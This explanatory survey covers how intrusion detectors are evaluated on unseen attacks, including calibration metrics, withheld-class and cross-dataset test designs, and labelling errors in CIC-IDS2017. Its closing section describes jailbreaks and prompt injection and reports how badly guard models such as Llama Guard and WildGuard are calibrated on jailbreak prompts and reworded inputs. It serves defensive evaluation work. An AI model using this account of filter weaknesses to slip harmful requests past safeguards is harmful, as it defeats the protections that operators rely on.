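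Alalawi's results on NSL-KDD follow the second row. The 17 new attack types in the test file belong to the four broad categories the models had learned, so labelling a new flood "denial of service" counts as correct. XGBoost's ECE of 0.206 includes such predictions as correct. Counting every prediction on a new type as an error would raise the ECE, because the model was already overconfident.

Adding an "unknown" label gives every input a correct answer, but by Bayes' rule the probability of that label depends on how common unseen attacks are. If an 80% probability of "unknown" is accurate in a test where 10% of flows come from unseen attacks, the correct probability for the same flows is only about 3.5% on a network where one flow in 1,000 does.

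### A perfect ranking with useless probabilities

Many papers avoid these choices by reporting AUROC, which depends only on the ranking of the scores. Applying any strictly increasing function g to every score preserves that ranking, because g(a) > g(b) exactly when a > b, so AUROC doesn't change.

For example, a detector gives two attacks attack probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and two benign flows 0.2 and 0.1. Now apply g(s) = 0.98 + 0.01s:

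| | Attacks | Benign flows | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.2, 0.1 | 1 | 0.025 |
| Transformed scores | 0.989, 0.988 | 0.982, 0.981 | 1 | 0.482 |

The ranking is still perfect, but the detector now gives harmless flows a 98% probability of being attacks.

Dhamija, Günther and Boult argue in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (2018) that an ideal measure for open-set systems should not change when someone rescales the scores without reordering them. When they squared the confidence scores of an existing ensemble and plotted its accuracy against its confidence, the squared version looked better, although it was the same system. Their argument is sound for choosing between two detectors that each get their own threshold. But a measure unaffected by rescaling cannot test calibration, because rescaling the scores changes calibration.

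### The OSCR curve and OpenAUC

AUROC for unseen against known inputs has another gap: it doesn't matter whether the classifier names the known inputs correctly. To include this, Dhamija and colleagues introduced the open-set classification rate (OSCR) curve. For each confidence threshold θ, it plots two quantities:

CCR(θ) = known inputs with the correct label and confidence above θ / all known inputs

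FPR(θ) = unseen inputs with confidence of at least θ / all unseen inputs

CCR is the correct classification rate. FPR, the false-positive rate, here means the share of unseen inputs that the system accepts as known, not the share of benign flows that cause false alarms.

Here are six flows:

| Flow | Kind | Confidence | Correct label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Known | 0.99 | Yes |
| B | Known | 0.95 | No |
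| C | Known | 0.90 | Yes |
| D | Known | 0.60 | Yes |
| E | Unseen | 0.92 | – |
| F | Unseen | 0.50 | – |

With θ at 0.93, the system accepts A and B but classifies only A correctly, so CCR is 1/4 and FPR is 0. With θ at 0.55, CCR is 3/4 and FPR is 1/2. With θ at zero, the system accepts everything, and CCR is still 3/4, which is the ordinary accuracy on the known flows.

The curve can lose its left end when a classifier is extremely confident. According to *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (2024), some methods give many inputs a probability of 1, to any reasonable precision. If 3% of unseen attacks have that score, no threshold can bring the FPR below 3% without rejecting everything.

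OSCR also treats all accepted unseen attacks alike, even though one classified as a port scan still causes an alert and one classified as benign does not.

*OpenAUC* (2022) turns the curve into a single number, the area under it. This equals the probability that the classifier labels a random known input correctly and also gives a random unseen input a higher novelty score:

OpenAUC = P(known input labelled correctly, and novelty of unseen > novelty of known)

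The six flows form eight known-unseen pairs. With low confidence as the novelty score, A counts for two pairs because it is classified correctly and with higher confidence than both unseen flows. C and D each count for one, and B counts for none because its label is wrong. OpenAUC is 4/8, or 0.5.

### Is OpenAUC accuracy times AUROC?

Wilkie and colleagues describe OpenAUC as the product of accuracy on known classes and open-set AUC, which is not the original definition. In the example, accuracy is 0.75 and AUROC is 6/8, so the product is 0.5625, while the original definition gives 0.5. The two agree only if the score separates correctly labelled inputs from unseen ones as well as it separates all known inputs from unseen ones.

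*OpenAUC* rejects this product as a measure, and swapping the confidence of B and C shows why. The swap is an improvement, since a threshold of 0.93 now accepts A and C, which are both correct, and OpenAUC rises to 0.625. But accuracy and AUROC both stay at 0.75, so the product does not change.

In a bird-recognition test in *OpenAUC*, a plain softmax classifier had an accuracy of 78.1% and, on the easiest unseen classes, an AUROC of 79.7%. The product of these two scores is 62.2%, 5 points lower than the OpenAUC of 67.2%.

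The OpenAUC values that Wilkie and colleagues report match the product of accuracy and AUROC. For CLOSR, their open-set method, 0.995276 × 0.974022 is 0.96942, the published figure. The product is close to the true OpenAUC when accuracy is this high, because the true value must lie between accuracy + AUROC − 1 and the smaller of accuracy and AUROC. That range is 0.9693 to 0.9740 for CLOSR and 0.7979 to 0.8013 for its strongest competitor. CLOSR's lead under the original definition is therefore between 0.168 and 0.176, which is consistent with the reported 0.171.

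OpenAUC averages over every possible threshold, including ones that accept most unseen inputs. *OpenAUC* acknowledges that this can mislead in safety-critical uses and suggests measuring only the relevant part of the curve. The metric depends only on labels and rankings, so, like AUROC, it does not measure calibration.

### One figure per attack

An average over unseen attacks can hide the one that gets through. When Alalawi withheld seven attack families in turn from UNSW-NB15, the model gave the flows in each family these average probabilities of being benign:

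| Withheld family | Average probability of "benign" |
|---|---|
| Backdoor | 0.01 |
| Denial of service | 0.02 |
| Worms | 0.03 |
| Exploits | 0.07 |
| Shellcode | 0.08 |
| Reconnaissance | 0.12 |
| Fuzzers | 0.59 |

The average of the seven is 0.13, which does not describe Fuzzers at all.

Averaging over known categories causes a similar problem. The usual ECE for several classes, called top-label ECE, measures calibration only for the predicted class. Class-wise ECE, also a standard definition, averages the errors of the individual classes. For the same XGBoost predictions on the NSL-KDD test file, top-label ECE was 0.206, while class-wise ECE over the five categories was 0.084.

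When a test set contains only attacks, the average gap between the stated attack probability and the outcome equals the average probability of "benign", so a large gap does not prove that the detector is miscalibrated. Suppose a detector gives 100 flows an attack probability of 0.1, and 10 of them are attacks. The detector is perfectly calibrated on those 100 flows, but its gap on the 10 attacks alone is 0.9. To test calibration, the evaluator must mix the attack with other traffic in a stated proportion. The average probability of "benign" is still worth reporting because it measures how strongly the detector mistakes the attack for benign traffic.

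### Bins and small samples

ECE is rarely zero even for a perfectly calibrated detector, because the accuracy in each bin varies by chance. With n independent predictions in a bin and a true accuracy of p, the expected gap is roughly

0.8 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

If accuracy is about 0.9 everywhere, 1,500 predictions in 15 equal bins produce an ECE of about 0.024 by chance alone. With 150,000 predictions, the ECE from chance is about 0.0024. A small test can therefore make a good detector look worse than a mediocre one tested on more data. Alalawi notes that statisticians have developed estimators that correct for this bias.

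Having too few bins causes the opposite problem. Overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel out, as they did for the second classifier at the start of this section. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE on the same data, but it leaves fewer predictions in each part.

Choosing bins is harder for intrusion detectors because most of their predictions are close to certain. If 99% of predictions have confidence above 0.99, ten equal-width bins put nearly all of them in one bin. Alalawi used 15 bins with equal numbers of predictions and also reported the Brier score, which needs no bins.

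### Decision curves

A low calibration error does not tell a security team whether the detector is worth using. Decision curves, which are standard in clinical prediction, address this with a quantity called net benefit. For N flows and an alert threshold t,

net benefit = true alerts / N − (false alerts / N) × t / (1 − t)

The last factor, t / (1 − t), converts false alarms into the same units as caught attacks. If a missed attack is 10 times as harmful as a false alarm, the best threshold t for a calibrated detector is 1/11. The factor is then 1/10, so ten false alarms cancel out one caught attack.

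Suppose 100 of 10,000 flows are attacks, and the detector flags 80 of them along with 300 benign flows. Its net benefit is 0.008 − 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.005, which is as good as catching 50 attacks with no false alarms. If it flagged 900 benign flows instead, the net benefit would be −0.001, and the team would do better to ignore it, since flagging nothing always scores zero. The curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so teams that weigh false alarms against missed attacks differently can use the same graph.

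Net benefit is sensitive to calibration because it applies the threshold directly to the stated probability. Alalawi's published costs on NSL-KDD convert into net benefit when a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm:

| Policy | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, original probabilities | about 0.40 |
| Flag every record | about 0.53 |
| XGBoost, recalibrated on labelled test records | about 0.56 |

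Even after recalibration, the model's net benefit was only slightly higher than that of flagging everything, mainly because 57% of the test records are attacks. Flagging everything would be useless on a network with few attacks. Net benefit, like ECE, depends on the mix of traffic in the test data.

### What recent papers mean by calibration

Many recent papers on open-set recognition do not measure calibration. *Teaching Pretrained Language Models to Abstain on Unseen Radio Signals* (2026) reports accuracy, AUROC, OSCR and a false-positive rate, which depend only on labels and the order of the scores. Zhao and colleagues set out to reduce overconfidence when classifying traffic from industrial control systems, but they report accuracy, precision, recall, F1 and the share of unknown flows detected. Those results can show that the system rejects more unknown flows, but not that its confidence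 in the flows it accepts is more accurate. In *Revisiting Unknowns* (2026), "calibration" refers to a change in training that lowers confidence when the model has little evidence for a class.

*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) measures calibration against whether the system's decision is wrong. A decision is wrong if the system accepts an unknown input, rejects a known one, or accepts a known input under the wrong class. An input from an unseen class therefore has a correct answer, which is to reject it. Suppose the system gives a flow probabilities of 0.7 for port scan, 0.1 for other known classes and 0.2 for unknown. The probability of error is 0.3 if it accepts the flow as a port scan and 0.8 if it rejects the flow.

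Their method, MPRisk, combines these risks into a score that ranks decisions by how likely they are to be wrong. A separate step, fitted to labelled decisions, then turns the score into a probability. They compared MPRisk with HolUE, an earlier method from the same group. A ranking score of 1 means the method puts all the errors first, and 0 means it does no better than random order.

| Benchmark | Ranking, MPRisk | Ranking, HolUE | ECE, MPRisk | ECE, HolUE |
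|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (IJB-C) | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.020 | 0.049 |
| Whales | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.137 | 0.125 |
| Questions by topic (Yahoo Answers) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.228 | 0.314 |
| Encyclopedia topics (DBPedia) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.416 | 0.407 |

In three of the four rows, the method with the better ranking has the worse calibration. An ECE of 0.416 is very poor for probabilities that were already recalibrated. The labelled decisions used for recalibration involved different identities and topics from those in the test. A security team would similarly have to calibrate on old attacks and hope that the result carried over to new ones. None of the benchmarks involved network traffic.

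In *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measure coverage, which is how often a set of plausible labels contains the true one, rather than assessing single probabilities. They prove that the coverage of an ordinary conformal method can fall below its target by as much as the probability that the next label is new. With a target of 90% and a 20% chance of a new label, coverage falls to between 70% and 80%. Their method can add a "joker" to the set to represent all labels not yet seen.

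To decide when to add it, they build on the Good–Turing estimate:

P(next label is new) ≈ labels seen exactly once / number of examples

If 20 kinds of attack each appear once among 1,000 recorded incidents, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 2%. This estimate assumes that the next incident comes from the same source as the recorded ones, but attackers change their methods. It also fails on the usual datasets. In Lycos2017, for example, the rarest class has 11 flows, so no label appears exactly once and the estimate is zero, however many other attacks exist.

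These approaches differ mainly in how they set the share of unseen inputs. Erlygin and colleagues first assume that half of all inputs are unknown, then correct the result with labelled decisions. Xie and colleagues estimate the share from rare labels, and Alalawi waits for labels from the new traffic. None of these methods gives a trustworthy share before a network attack arrives. It is safer to report calibration for several shares, so that readers can use the one closest to the share in their own network.

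### A minimum report for one detector

Here is a report for an invented detector that gives each flow an attack probability of either 0.01 or 0.90. The accepted answers are "attack" and "benign". The known test traffic has 9,030 benign flows and 970 attacks:

| Stated probability | Flows | Attacks among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,000 | 90 |
| 0.90 | 1,000 | 880 |

The evaluator also withheld two attacks from training and tested the detector on 500 flows of each. The detector assigns an attack probability of 0.90 to 400 flows of attack A but to only 50 flows of attack B. A missed attack is 10 times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, which flags 1.3% of benign flows.

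| Measure | Known attacks | Unseen attack A | Unseen attack B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 90.7% | 80% | 10% |
| Average probability of "benign" | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.90 |
| AUROC against benign flows | 0.947 | 0.893 | 0.543 |
| ECE, known traffic only | 0.002 | – | – |
| ECE, one unseen flow per 100 known | – | 0.003 | 0.011 |
| ECE, one unseen flow per 10 known | – | 0.023 | 0.082 |
| Net benefit, 100 such attacks among the benign flows | 0.0086 | 0.0074 | −0.0002 |

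When one flow in 100 comes from unseen attack B, the detector misses 90% of the attack's flows, even though its ECE of 0.011 would look excellent on its own. Its net benefit is negative because the harm from its false alarms slightly outweighs the value of its few detections.

This detector has only two possible scores, so the choice of bins does not matter. For a real detector, the report should state the number and type of bins, the Brier score, and the uncertainty. With 500 independent flows, the 95% interval for attack B's detection rate is about 7% to 13%. With 11 flows, as in Lycos2017's Heartbleed class, catching one would give an interval of about 0.2% to 41%. Flows from a single attack session are often nearly identical, so the real uncertainty is usually larger than these intervals indicate.

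## How unseen attacks are simulated in tests

Researchers seldom have recordings of attacks that nobody knew about at the time, so they simulate them with old data by leaving some attacks out of the training set and including them in the test. The results depend on which attacks they leave out, which similar attacks stay in training, and how the dataset's makers produced and labelled the traffic.

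### Four test designs

| Design | What is new in the test | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold one attack class | One type of attack, on the same network | The detector can catch that attack without examples | Whether it would catch other attacks |
| Use an official split with new types | Several types of attack and a different mix of traffic | The detector copes with attacks that the researcher did not choose | Which of the changes caused the errors |
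| Train on one dataset, test on another | The network, the attack tools and often the year | The detector has learned more than the habits of one laboratory | Which of the changes caused the errors |
| Split by time | Whatever changed after the cut-off date | The detector would have coped with what came next | Whether anything new came next |

Withholding a class from training works with any labelled dataset, but it lets the researcher choose which attacks count as unseen. An official split fixes that choice in advance by including attack types in the test set that are absent from the training set. The best-known examples are the test files of the KDD Cup 1999 data and NSL-KDD. According to OpenML's description of the competition data, the test data also follow a different probability distribution from the training data, so a detector's errors can come from the new attack types, the changed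 mix of old ones, or both. Researchers have also reused these test files for more than 25 years, which gives them many chances to favour methods that happen to suit the files.

Splitting the data by time comes closest to real use, since a deployed detector always trains on the past. However, the common datasets are poorly suited to it. Rosay and colleagues consider the five consecutive days of CIC-IDS2017 too short for studying how traffic changes. The dataset's web attacks also all took place on Thursday morning, so training on Monday to Wednesday and testing on Thursday would be a withheld-class test.

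### The zero-day detection rate

In 2021, researchers gave the withheld-class test its own metric. Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues (2021), in *From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection*, withheld each attack class in turn and calculated

zero-day detection rate = withheld attacks flagged as malicious / all withheld attacks

They tested a random forest and a neural network on two versions of UNSW-NB15. One has the original features, and the other has 43 features in NetFlow, a standard format for flow records. Both versions come from the same captured packets. These are some of the random forest's results:

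| Withheld attack | Original features | NetFlow features |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits | 94.4% | 59.3% |
| Fuzzers | 14.8% | 51.3% |
| Generic | 59.1% | 99.1% |
| Reconnaissance | 89.1% | 99.6% |
| Backdoor | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Average of all nine attacks | 80.7% | 87.4% |

The averages are fairly close, but the attacks that are hard to detect differ between the two versions. Exploits are easy to detect with the original features and hard with NetFlow, while Generic attacks are the reverse. A low rate therefore depends on the feature set and the model as well as the attack. For example, with the original features, the neural network caught 95.9% of the Generic attacks, which were hard for the forest to detect.

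Sarhan and colleagues credit the higher average to the NetFlow features. That may be right, but the tools also divided the packets into flows differently. The original version has 321,283 attack flows and the NetFlow version only 95,053.

The metric also ignores false alarms, so a detector that flagged all traffic would score 100%. Even in this careful experiment, the detection rates for different attacks are not fully comparable, because the false-alarm rates differed. With the original features, the forest wrongly flagged 0.06% of benign flows when it trained without Fuzzers, compared with 0.33% to 0.38% when it trained without one of the other attacks. At that higher false-alarm rate, it would probably have caught more than 14.8% of the Fuzzers.

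To explain the low rates, Sarhan and colleagues measured the Wasserstein distance between the feature distributions of the training and test sets. This distance is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. On the original features, the average distance was about 1.0 with Generic withheld, 0.5 with Exploits or Fuzzers withheld, and 0.2 for most other attacks. They conclude that detectors miss attacks whose features are distinctive.

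However, the measure partly reflects how common each attack is. Suppose every known flow has the value 0 on some feature, and every flow of the withheld attack has the value 1. The distance then equals the withheld attack's share of the test set, so it is 0.6 if the attack makes up 60% of the flows and 0.01 if it makes up 1%. Generic, Exploits and Fuzzers are the three most common attack types in UNSW-NB15, so they would tend to have the largest distances anyway. Both models also caught at least 90% of the Exploits, despite the large distance.

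### Which attacks to withhold

Matejek and colleagues trained 14 models that each lacked one attack, but they evaluated the SAFE-NID safeguard on only three of those attacks: FTP-Patator, SSH-Patator and Infiltration. They chose attacks with many packets and a large drop in recall, without regard to the safeguard's results. This is a reasonable way to find cases where a classifier needs help, but it leaves out attacks that the classifier caught some of the time, which account for more missed packets. In the test data, the convolutional network missed about 92,000 packets of DoS Hulk and 86,000 of DDoS when it had not trained on them, compared with 77,000 for the three chosen attacks together. The safeguard's AUROC of about 0.97 or higher may not apply to the missed packets from the attacks left out.

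Wilkie and colleagues tested on two unseen classes that have very few examples in Lycos2017, with only 11 Heartbleed flows and 12 SQL injection flows. CLAD's average AUROC on the two classes was 0.061 higher than that of the best competing model. Ranking one Heartbleed flow below all benign traffic instead of above it would lower a detector's average by 0.045, so two such flows would more than erase CLAD's lead.

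Wilkie and colleagues report that CLAD's lead is statistically significant, but their test compares 20 training runs on the same 23 attack flows, so it cannot show that CLAD would also lead on 23 different flows.

Even those 23 flows are not independent examples, because they come from effectively one session of each attack. The timetable on the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's *IDS 2017* page shows that SQL injection lasted two minutes, from 10:40 to 10:42, and Heartbleed lasted twenty. Each time, one machine attacked one server.

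Counting packets instead of flows can hide how few independent examples a test contains. Matejek and colleagues counted 20,181 packets with content in the Heartbleed attack, or about 1,800 per flow. A packet-level test on half of them would have about 10,000 cases and a very narrow error margin, but the packets would all come from the same twenty minutes.

A withheld attack may also closely resemble one in the training data. The SQL injection began five minutes after the end of a cross-site scripting attack that Wilkie and colleagues kept in training, and both attacks came from the same machine and targeted the same web server. Heartbleed had no such close match in training, which may help explain why their ordinary classifier did so much worse on it.

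Withholding whole families, as Zaro did, removes the help a detector gets from training on related attacks, but evaluators must decide which attacks belong to a family. FTP-Patator and SSH-Patator, for example, guess passwords with the same tool but over different protocols. Evaluators can report results both with and without the related attacks in training. The difference shows how much the detector relied on them.

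Results are also hard to compare across papers because papers withhold different attacks. Sarhan and colleagues describe two earlier zero-shot detectors, both tested on NSL-KDD. One averaged 88.3% accuracy over the attacks in the dataset. The other reached 34.7% on a test with two particular attacks, where a decision tree reached only 13.6%. The second test may have been much harder, so the two figures do not show which detector is better.

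### Testing on a different network

When a test withholds an attack class from training, the same machines, users and software still appear in both the training and test data. Training on one dataset and testing on another is a much harder test. In *The Cross-Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Pajola and Conti (2022) complain that most researchers have treated each new dataset as just another testbed and overlooked its added potential.

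Matejek and colleagues simulated unseen attacks using two datasets, UNSW-NB15 from early 2015 and CIC-IDS2017 from July 2017. Half of the test packets were benign, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Network | CIC-IDS2017, included in training | CIC-IDS2017, after training on UNSW-NB15 | UNSW-NB15, included in training | UNSW-NB15, after training on CIC-IDS2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
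| Convolutional | 99.2% | 52.2% | 99.7% | 48.6% |
| Fully connected | 99.1% | 51.1% | 99.7% | 47.3% |
| Transformer | 99.4% | 40.2% | 99.7% | 48.9% |

All three networks were more than 99% accurate on familiar traffic, but on the other dataset they did about as well as a coin toss, or worse.

A model trained on UNSW-NB15 labelled only 17.8% of the benign packets in CIC-IDS2017 correctly and called the rest malicious. When trained on CIC-IDS2017, the model labelled 95.8% of the benign packets in UNSW-NB15 correctly but missed nearly all the attacks. This breakdown appears to describe the transformer, because it yields that network's overall accuracy.

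The first case shows why a detection rate means little without a false-alarm rate. The model flagged 92% of Slowloris packets and 87% of Infiltration packets, although it had never trained on either attack. Because it also flagged 82% of harmless packets, its alerts carried almost no information despite these high detection rates.

The cause of the collapse is hard to identify because the two datasets differ in so many ways. They came from different laboratories, with different attack tools and simulated users. The share of web pages that Firefox loaded over an encrypted connection also rose from about 30% to 60% between the two recordings. Matejek and colleagues suspect that this increase in encryption contributed to the false alarms, since UNSW-NB15 has very little encrypted benign traffic.

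### New traffic is often harmless

The cross-dataset test also shows that a novelty score can produce many false alarms on harmless traffic it has not seen before. With the transformer and a threshold that flags 5% of familiar packets, SAFE-NID's safeguard flagged 73% of the packets from CIC-IDS2017. Attacks made up only half of all the packets in that dataset, so even if the safeguard caught every attack, it also flagged at least 46% of the harmless packets. For UNSW-NB15, where it flagged 78% of packets, the same calculation gives at least 55%.

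The safeguard correctly flagged the traffic as unfamiliar, and the classifier's labels for it were unreliable. But a novelty score alone cannot distinguish a new attack from a new application, so a security team that moved its detector to another network would have to investigate much of that network's ordinary traffic.

Withheld-class tests hide this problem because everything new in them is an attack. Suppose a company installs a new video-call program that produces 1,000 flows a day, and an intruder produces 10. A detector that flags 90% of each will raise 900 false alarms and 9 correct alerts, so only about 1% of these alerts are attacks. In a test without the video calls, the same detector would catch 90% of the attack flows and raise none of those 900 false alarms. Evaluators could also withhold a harmless application from training and report how often the detector flags it.

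### Errors in CIC-IDS2017

Much of the evidence on unseen attacks comes from the CIC-IDS2017 dataset, which has serious errors. In *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset*, Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen (2021) rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the data after tracing how its makers ran the attacks, built the flows and labelled them.

The most widespread error, which Rosay and colleagues also found, is that the closing packets of a connection become separate flows. These fragments make up 25.9% of the dataset and half of several attack classes. They contain no trace of the attack, so no detector could sensibly recognise it from them. Fragments from a withheld attack also look like those from known attacks. A detector could therefore score better on "unseen" flows by learning what the end of a connection looks like, or score worse for failing to find an attack in a fragment that shows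 no sign of one.

Other errors affect the attacks themselves:

- The dataset's makers labelled flows by their addresses and the time of day, without checking their contents. Many flows in the web brute force and cross-site scripting classes carry no data from the attacker, so no attack took place in them.
- DoS Hulk is supposed to tie up a server by keeping connections open. The version in the dataset asked the server to close them, which made the attack ineffective. By Rosay and colleagues' counts, Hulk accounts for 41% of all attack flows.
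- The makers did not document whether they varied the settings of each attack tool. If they used one configuration, each class represents a single way of running a single program.

Rosay and colleagues also found 34 features that the software had calculated wrongly. The later version of the program that they examined swapped the counts for two pairs of connection signals. They found signs of the same faults in all five of the institute's datasets that relied on this software, including the 2018 successor, CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which several studies of unseen attacks use. *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (Liu, Engelen and colleagues, 2022) presents a case study of errors in the 2017 and 2018 datasets.

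Rosay and colleagues' random forest was 99.90% accurate on the faulty data and 99.96% accurate on the repaired version, so its high accuracy did not reveal the faults. A flexible model can learn the quirks of faulty data as easily as real signs of an attack, and it can still score well if the test data has the same quirks.

Matejek and colleagues avoided the leftover fragments by working with packets and dropping the empty ones. They kept attempted attacks that never delivered their payload, because they consider it useful to observe how an attack develops.

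### How information leaks into training

A test can also be too easy when incidental details in the training data identify the attacks. The original CIC-IDS2017 files include addresses and timestamps, which Engelen and colleagues warn against using as features. Fixed machines launched the attacks at fixed times, so a model could recognize attacks by their source and time without learning anything else about them. Sarhan and colleagues removed these columns and the port numbers.

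Random splits cause a less obvious leak between training and test data. Matejek and colleagues assigned individual packets at random, so packets from one connection could land in both sets. They used about 2% of the benign packets for training and validation, which gives a connection with 50 packets about a 65% chance of contributing at least one. This can make the familiar traffic in the test look more familiar than it should, so a novelty score seems to work better than it does, even though the withheld attack remains unseen. On a working network, the detector would not have trained on any packets from a new connection. Assigning whole connections or whole days to one side of the split would prevent this leak.

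The third leak comes from tuning. Zhao and colleagues, for instance, chose their noise levels using samples from the unknown classes, which a defender would not have. Wilkie and colleagues were stricter and tuned their models only on known classes. When they needed unseen attacks for further experiments, they withheld two other classes from the training data instead of using Heartbleed or SQL injection.

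### What makes a zero-day attack new

All four designs treat an attack as new if no training example had its label. Jibunoh and colleagues argue that this is the wrong criterion, because a real zero-day attack exploits a new vulnerability but the attacker's behaviour may be quite ordinary.

The researchers base this on three collections of incidents. Google's Project Zero supplied 380 records from 2014 to 2025, and the website Zero-day.cz supplied 892 from 2006 to 2025. The researchers gathered another 42, covering four years, from vulnerability databases and security companies. Removing duplicates left 937 records. They used ChatGPT for a first pass at sorting the vulnerabilities into types, then checked every label by hand. About 71% of the Project Zero records involve memory corruption, in which an attacker makes a program overwrite or misuse its own memory.

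Jibunoh and colleagues used only the 42 incidents to examine what was new about each attack. They conclude that the novelty lay in the vulnerability and not necessarily in what the attacker did with it. Their main example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library. An attacker could send a server text that, once logged, made the server fetch and run code from elsewhere. Attackers have run their own code on other people's servers for decades, but nobody had realised that a logging library would let them.

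Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks from the number of records. Every incident in the two large collections involves an undisclosed vulnerability because the collections include only such attacks. The more interesting claim, that the behaviour need not be new, rests on the 42 incidents, for which the researchers used written details such as the root cause and attack method rather than traffic recordings. A familiar technique can still look unusual on a particular network. For example, a server that has never fetched code from the internet may stand out when it first does so, even if analysts know the technique well.

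Two further arguments in the paper are weak. Jibunoh and colleagues note that no machine-learning detector reportedly found Log4Shell in the eight years before its disclosure, but an intrusion detector monitors traffic, and a flaw that nobody exploits produces no attack traffic. They also infer from the speed of patching that many supposed zero-day detections happened after disclosure, but patch dates only show how fast vendors reacted and don't reveal how anyone detected an attack. The paper also gives 63 out of 344 as 47.7%, when it is 18%.

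An older experiment that Sarhan and colleagues describe supports their main point better. A researcher tested Snort, a signature-based detector, on 183 attacks unknown to its rules, and it still caught 17% of them. Because signatures match only stored patterns, some attacks on new vulnerabilities must have contained old patterns. The other 83% could have looked new or like normal traffic.

The standard tests fit the security definition of a zero-day attack poorly. FTP-Patator and SSH-Patator, two of the three attacks in SAFE-NID's main test, guess passwords and exploit no software flaw. Heartbleed was a real zero-day vulnerability, but it became public in 2014, three years before the institute recorded its attack. Jibunoh and colleagues list Heartbleed among the attacks that often look statistically normal, but in Lycos2017, detectors trained only on benign traffic ranked it as highly unusual.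 The laboratory's attack had roughly 1,800 packets per flow, so it may have been much noisier than a careful intruder's.

Jibunoh and colleagues want more effort spent finding vulnerabilities before attackers do. They point to Anthropic's Mythos model, which found a flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. But they grant that detecting new behaviour is useful, as long as nobody equates it with detecting zero-day attacks. A defender has reasons to want both, because finding software flaws doesn't stop an attacker who guesses a password, and a new tool for exploiting an old flaw can still get past a detector that has never seen its traffic. A withheld-class test is relevant to those cases, provided researchers describe it as a test on unseen classes.

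### Attackers who imitate normal traffic

The people who ran the attacks in the laboratory datasets had no reason to hide. They started a standard tool at a scheduled time and let it run. A real intruder may work slowly, send little data, or use stolen passwords and ordinary administration software. Jibunoh and colleagues also mention errors in the business logic of cloud services, which an attacker can exploit without disguise because the requests already look statistically normal.

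Similarity and disagreement scores are both vulnerable to this kind of imitation, because neither can easily detect an attack that falls among benign training examples. Matejek and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn the distribution of the training data are known to be vulnerable to deliberate manipulation, but they exclude attackers who know about the safeguard and design their traffic to evade it. Wilkie and colleagues have not tested CLAD or CLOSR against such attackers either.

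Imitating ordinary users limits what an attacker can do, because a flood that sends as little traffic as an ordinary user no longer overwhelms a server. Stealing a few documents requires far less traffic, so it is easier to hide. A detection rate measured on noisy floods and rapid password guessing is therefore likely to overstate how often a detector would catch a patient intruder.

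## Unseen attacks on language models and the confidence of prompt filters

A prompt filter, or guard model, checks what people send to a language model and often what the model replies. It labels each text as safe or harmful and attaches a probability, which an application can use to decide whether to block the text, let it through or send it to a person. Some filters look for harmful requests in general, including jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give an answer it would normally refuse. Others look for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker inserts into a prompt, email or web page that the model processes.

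### Reading a probability from two tokens

Many filters are themselves language models, which calculate a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, obtain a filter's confidence by keeping only the tokens for the two labels and applying softmax to them:

P(safe) = exp(z_safe) / [exp(z_safe) + exp(z_unsafe)]

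With logits of 4 for "safe" and 1 for "unsafe", P(safe) is 0.95. The formula ignores every other token, so P(safe) would also be 0.95 if the model gave "safe" a 1.9% chance of coming next, "unsafe" 0.1% and all other tokens 98%.

Filters can also be biased towards one label even when the input has no content. When the input was a single space, WildGuard assigned "safe" a probability of 99.5%, while the stricter version of Nvidia's Aegis Guard assigned it 29.4%.

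As in network detection, developers train filters on known attacks, and a filter must give every input a known label, so it can confidently label a new jailbreak "safe". Language adds to the difficulty because the same request can be worded in many ways. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) found that filters' scores can change when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't, especially in smaller filters. Rewording a prompt takes seconds, so labelled examples can quickly go out of date.

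Whether a prompt counts as harmful also depends on the service's policy. A medical service may allow questions about drug doses that a children's app blocks. The same prompt then has two correct labels, and a probability that is well calibrated for one service can be wrong for the other.

### Calibration on general and attack prompts

Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine filters on twelve public benchmarks. The table covers the six filters that can classify prompts. It shows their expected calibration error (ECE) on seven general benchmarks and on a set of jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The last two columns show the ECE on the jailbreak prompts after recalibration.

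| Filter | General prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.693 | 0.656 | 0.587 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.596 | 0.576 | 0.350 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.462 | 0.445 | 0.363 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.227 | 0.404 | 0.408 | 0.545 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 0.220 | 0.544 | 0.519 | 0.525 |
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.349 | 0.343 | 0.262 |
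| Average | 0.211 | 0.508 | 0.491 | 0.439 |

(The paper prints an average of 0.540 for jailbreak prompts, which matches its own figures only without WildGuard.)

Calibration was much worse on jailbreaks for every filter. However, this was not a withheld-class test, because the filters' developers had chosen the training data, which may have included some of these attacks.

Temperature scaling barely helped when Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature on a different benchmark, which they did because labelled examples of the relevant prompts are often unavailable. It lowered Llama Guard's expected calibration error on one general benchmark from 0.286 to 0.260. Fitting the temperature on 100 labelled examples from the same source as the test prompts lowered the error to 0.199.

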